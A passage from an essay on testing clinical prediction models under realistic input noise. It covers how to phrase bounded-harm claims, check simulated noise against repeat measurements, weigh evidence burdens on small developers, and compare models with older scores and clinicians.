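This supports a claim of bounded harm for two named errors in one group of patients, not a claim that the model fails safely. A hospital can use it to see where the model might fail patients. A full report would also include results for other subgroups and show which way the predictions flipped.

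An abstract or a product label has less space, but one sentence can still give the main facts without needing the phrase "graceful degradation": "In patients with a regular heartbeat, ordinary errors in blood pressure and creatinine lowered sensitivity by 0.7 percentage points (95% interval: −0.3 to 1.7)."

### Objections to this standard

Simulated noise is not the same as real poor-quality data, and the data it is added to may be unrealistic too. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that the datasets used to test medical language models don't always match routine clinical data in structure, completeness and fit with the clinic's workflow. A test that adds realistic typing errors to an unrealistically tidy case description is therefore still unrealistic.

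The remedy is to check the simulation against real measurements. A repeat-measurement study is relatively cheap because, as the FDA points out, it doesn't require establishing who has the disease. Suppose a clinic measures 50 patients twice and estimates the score noise at τ = 0.28, with a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.35. Adding noise in that range would lower sensitivity by 0.4 to 1.0 points. This is below the limit of 2 points throughout, so uncertainty about the size of the noise doesn't undermine the claim.

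Repeat measurements taken under good conditions won't include the worst inputs. To test those, an investigator can look for patients whose first recording was so poor that a nurse repeated it, and run the frozen model on both recordings. If the simulation predicted a loss of 1 point and the real recordings show a loss of 5, the simulation has left something out. Comparing recordings of the same patient also avoids confusing poor quality with severe illness. Hospitals often delete failed first attempts, so a developer may have to ask in advance for them to be kept.

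**The burden is too high for small developers.** *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two major trade associations consider the FDA's draft at least somewhat redundant with existing guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which responds to a separate FDA discussion paper on generative AI, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, among others, but its concern is reasonable. In the example above, showing a loss to within one percentage point took 320 patients with the disease. If one patient in ten has the disease, a developer would need 3,200 consecutive patients or a long search through archives to find that many.

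The amount of evidence required should depend on the claim and on the risk. A developer with only 100 such patients would get an interval that extends to a loss of about 2.5 points. That can't support a limit of 2, and raising the limit to 3 afterwards would defeat its purpose. The developer can still publish the curve with its interval and make no promise about harm. Much of the other evidence, such as naming the noise and freezing the model, takes almost no effort to provide.

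The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. On that basis, software that reorders a radiologist's list needs less evidence than software that sends patients home without human review, provided that the radiologist still reads every scan in time. Li and Plebani also favour tiered requirements for machine learning in laboratories. They suggest that a lighter process may suit tools for running the laboratory, but note that these can still affect patients by causing repeat tests or rejected samples. A small company whose product sends patients home should have to meet the same standard as a large one, because the harm from a missed patient doesn't depend on the company's size.

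Older tests and clinicians are held to this standard only in part. ECG standards required noise testing decades ago, as Moody recounts, and laboratories have long worked within limits on analytical error. But many risk scores and human judgements have never been tested under noise, and applying a strict rule only to new models could leave patients with something worse.

Developers should test the alternatives under the same noise to make the comparison fair. The FDA recommends comparing a diagnostic device with a clinician, another validated device or standard care on the same patients. Suppose that certain blood pressure errors reduce the new model's sensitivity from 95.0% to 92.5% and an older score's from 93% to 88%. The new model's drop exceeds its 2-point limit, but the older score would miss 45 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease. The clinic should probably use the new model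 and take more careful blood pressure readings. The developer can then claim that the model is more accurate than the older score under these errors, but not that its loss of sensitivity stays within the limit.

A comparison with clinicians should let them work as they normally do. A cardiologist who sees an unreadable trace can ask for another, so forcing an answer would make the model look better than it is. The test should also include disturbances that people handle easily, such as the enhanced contrast that made the scaphoid model miss many fractures.
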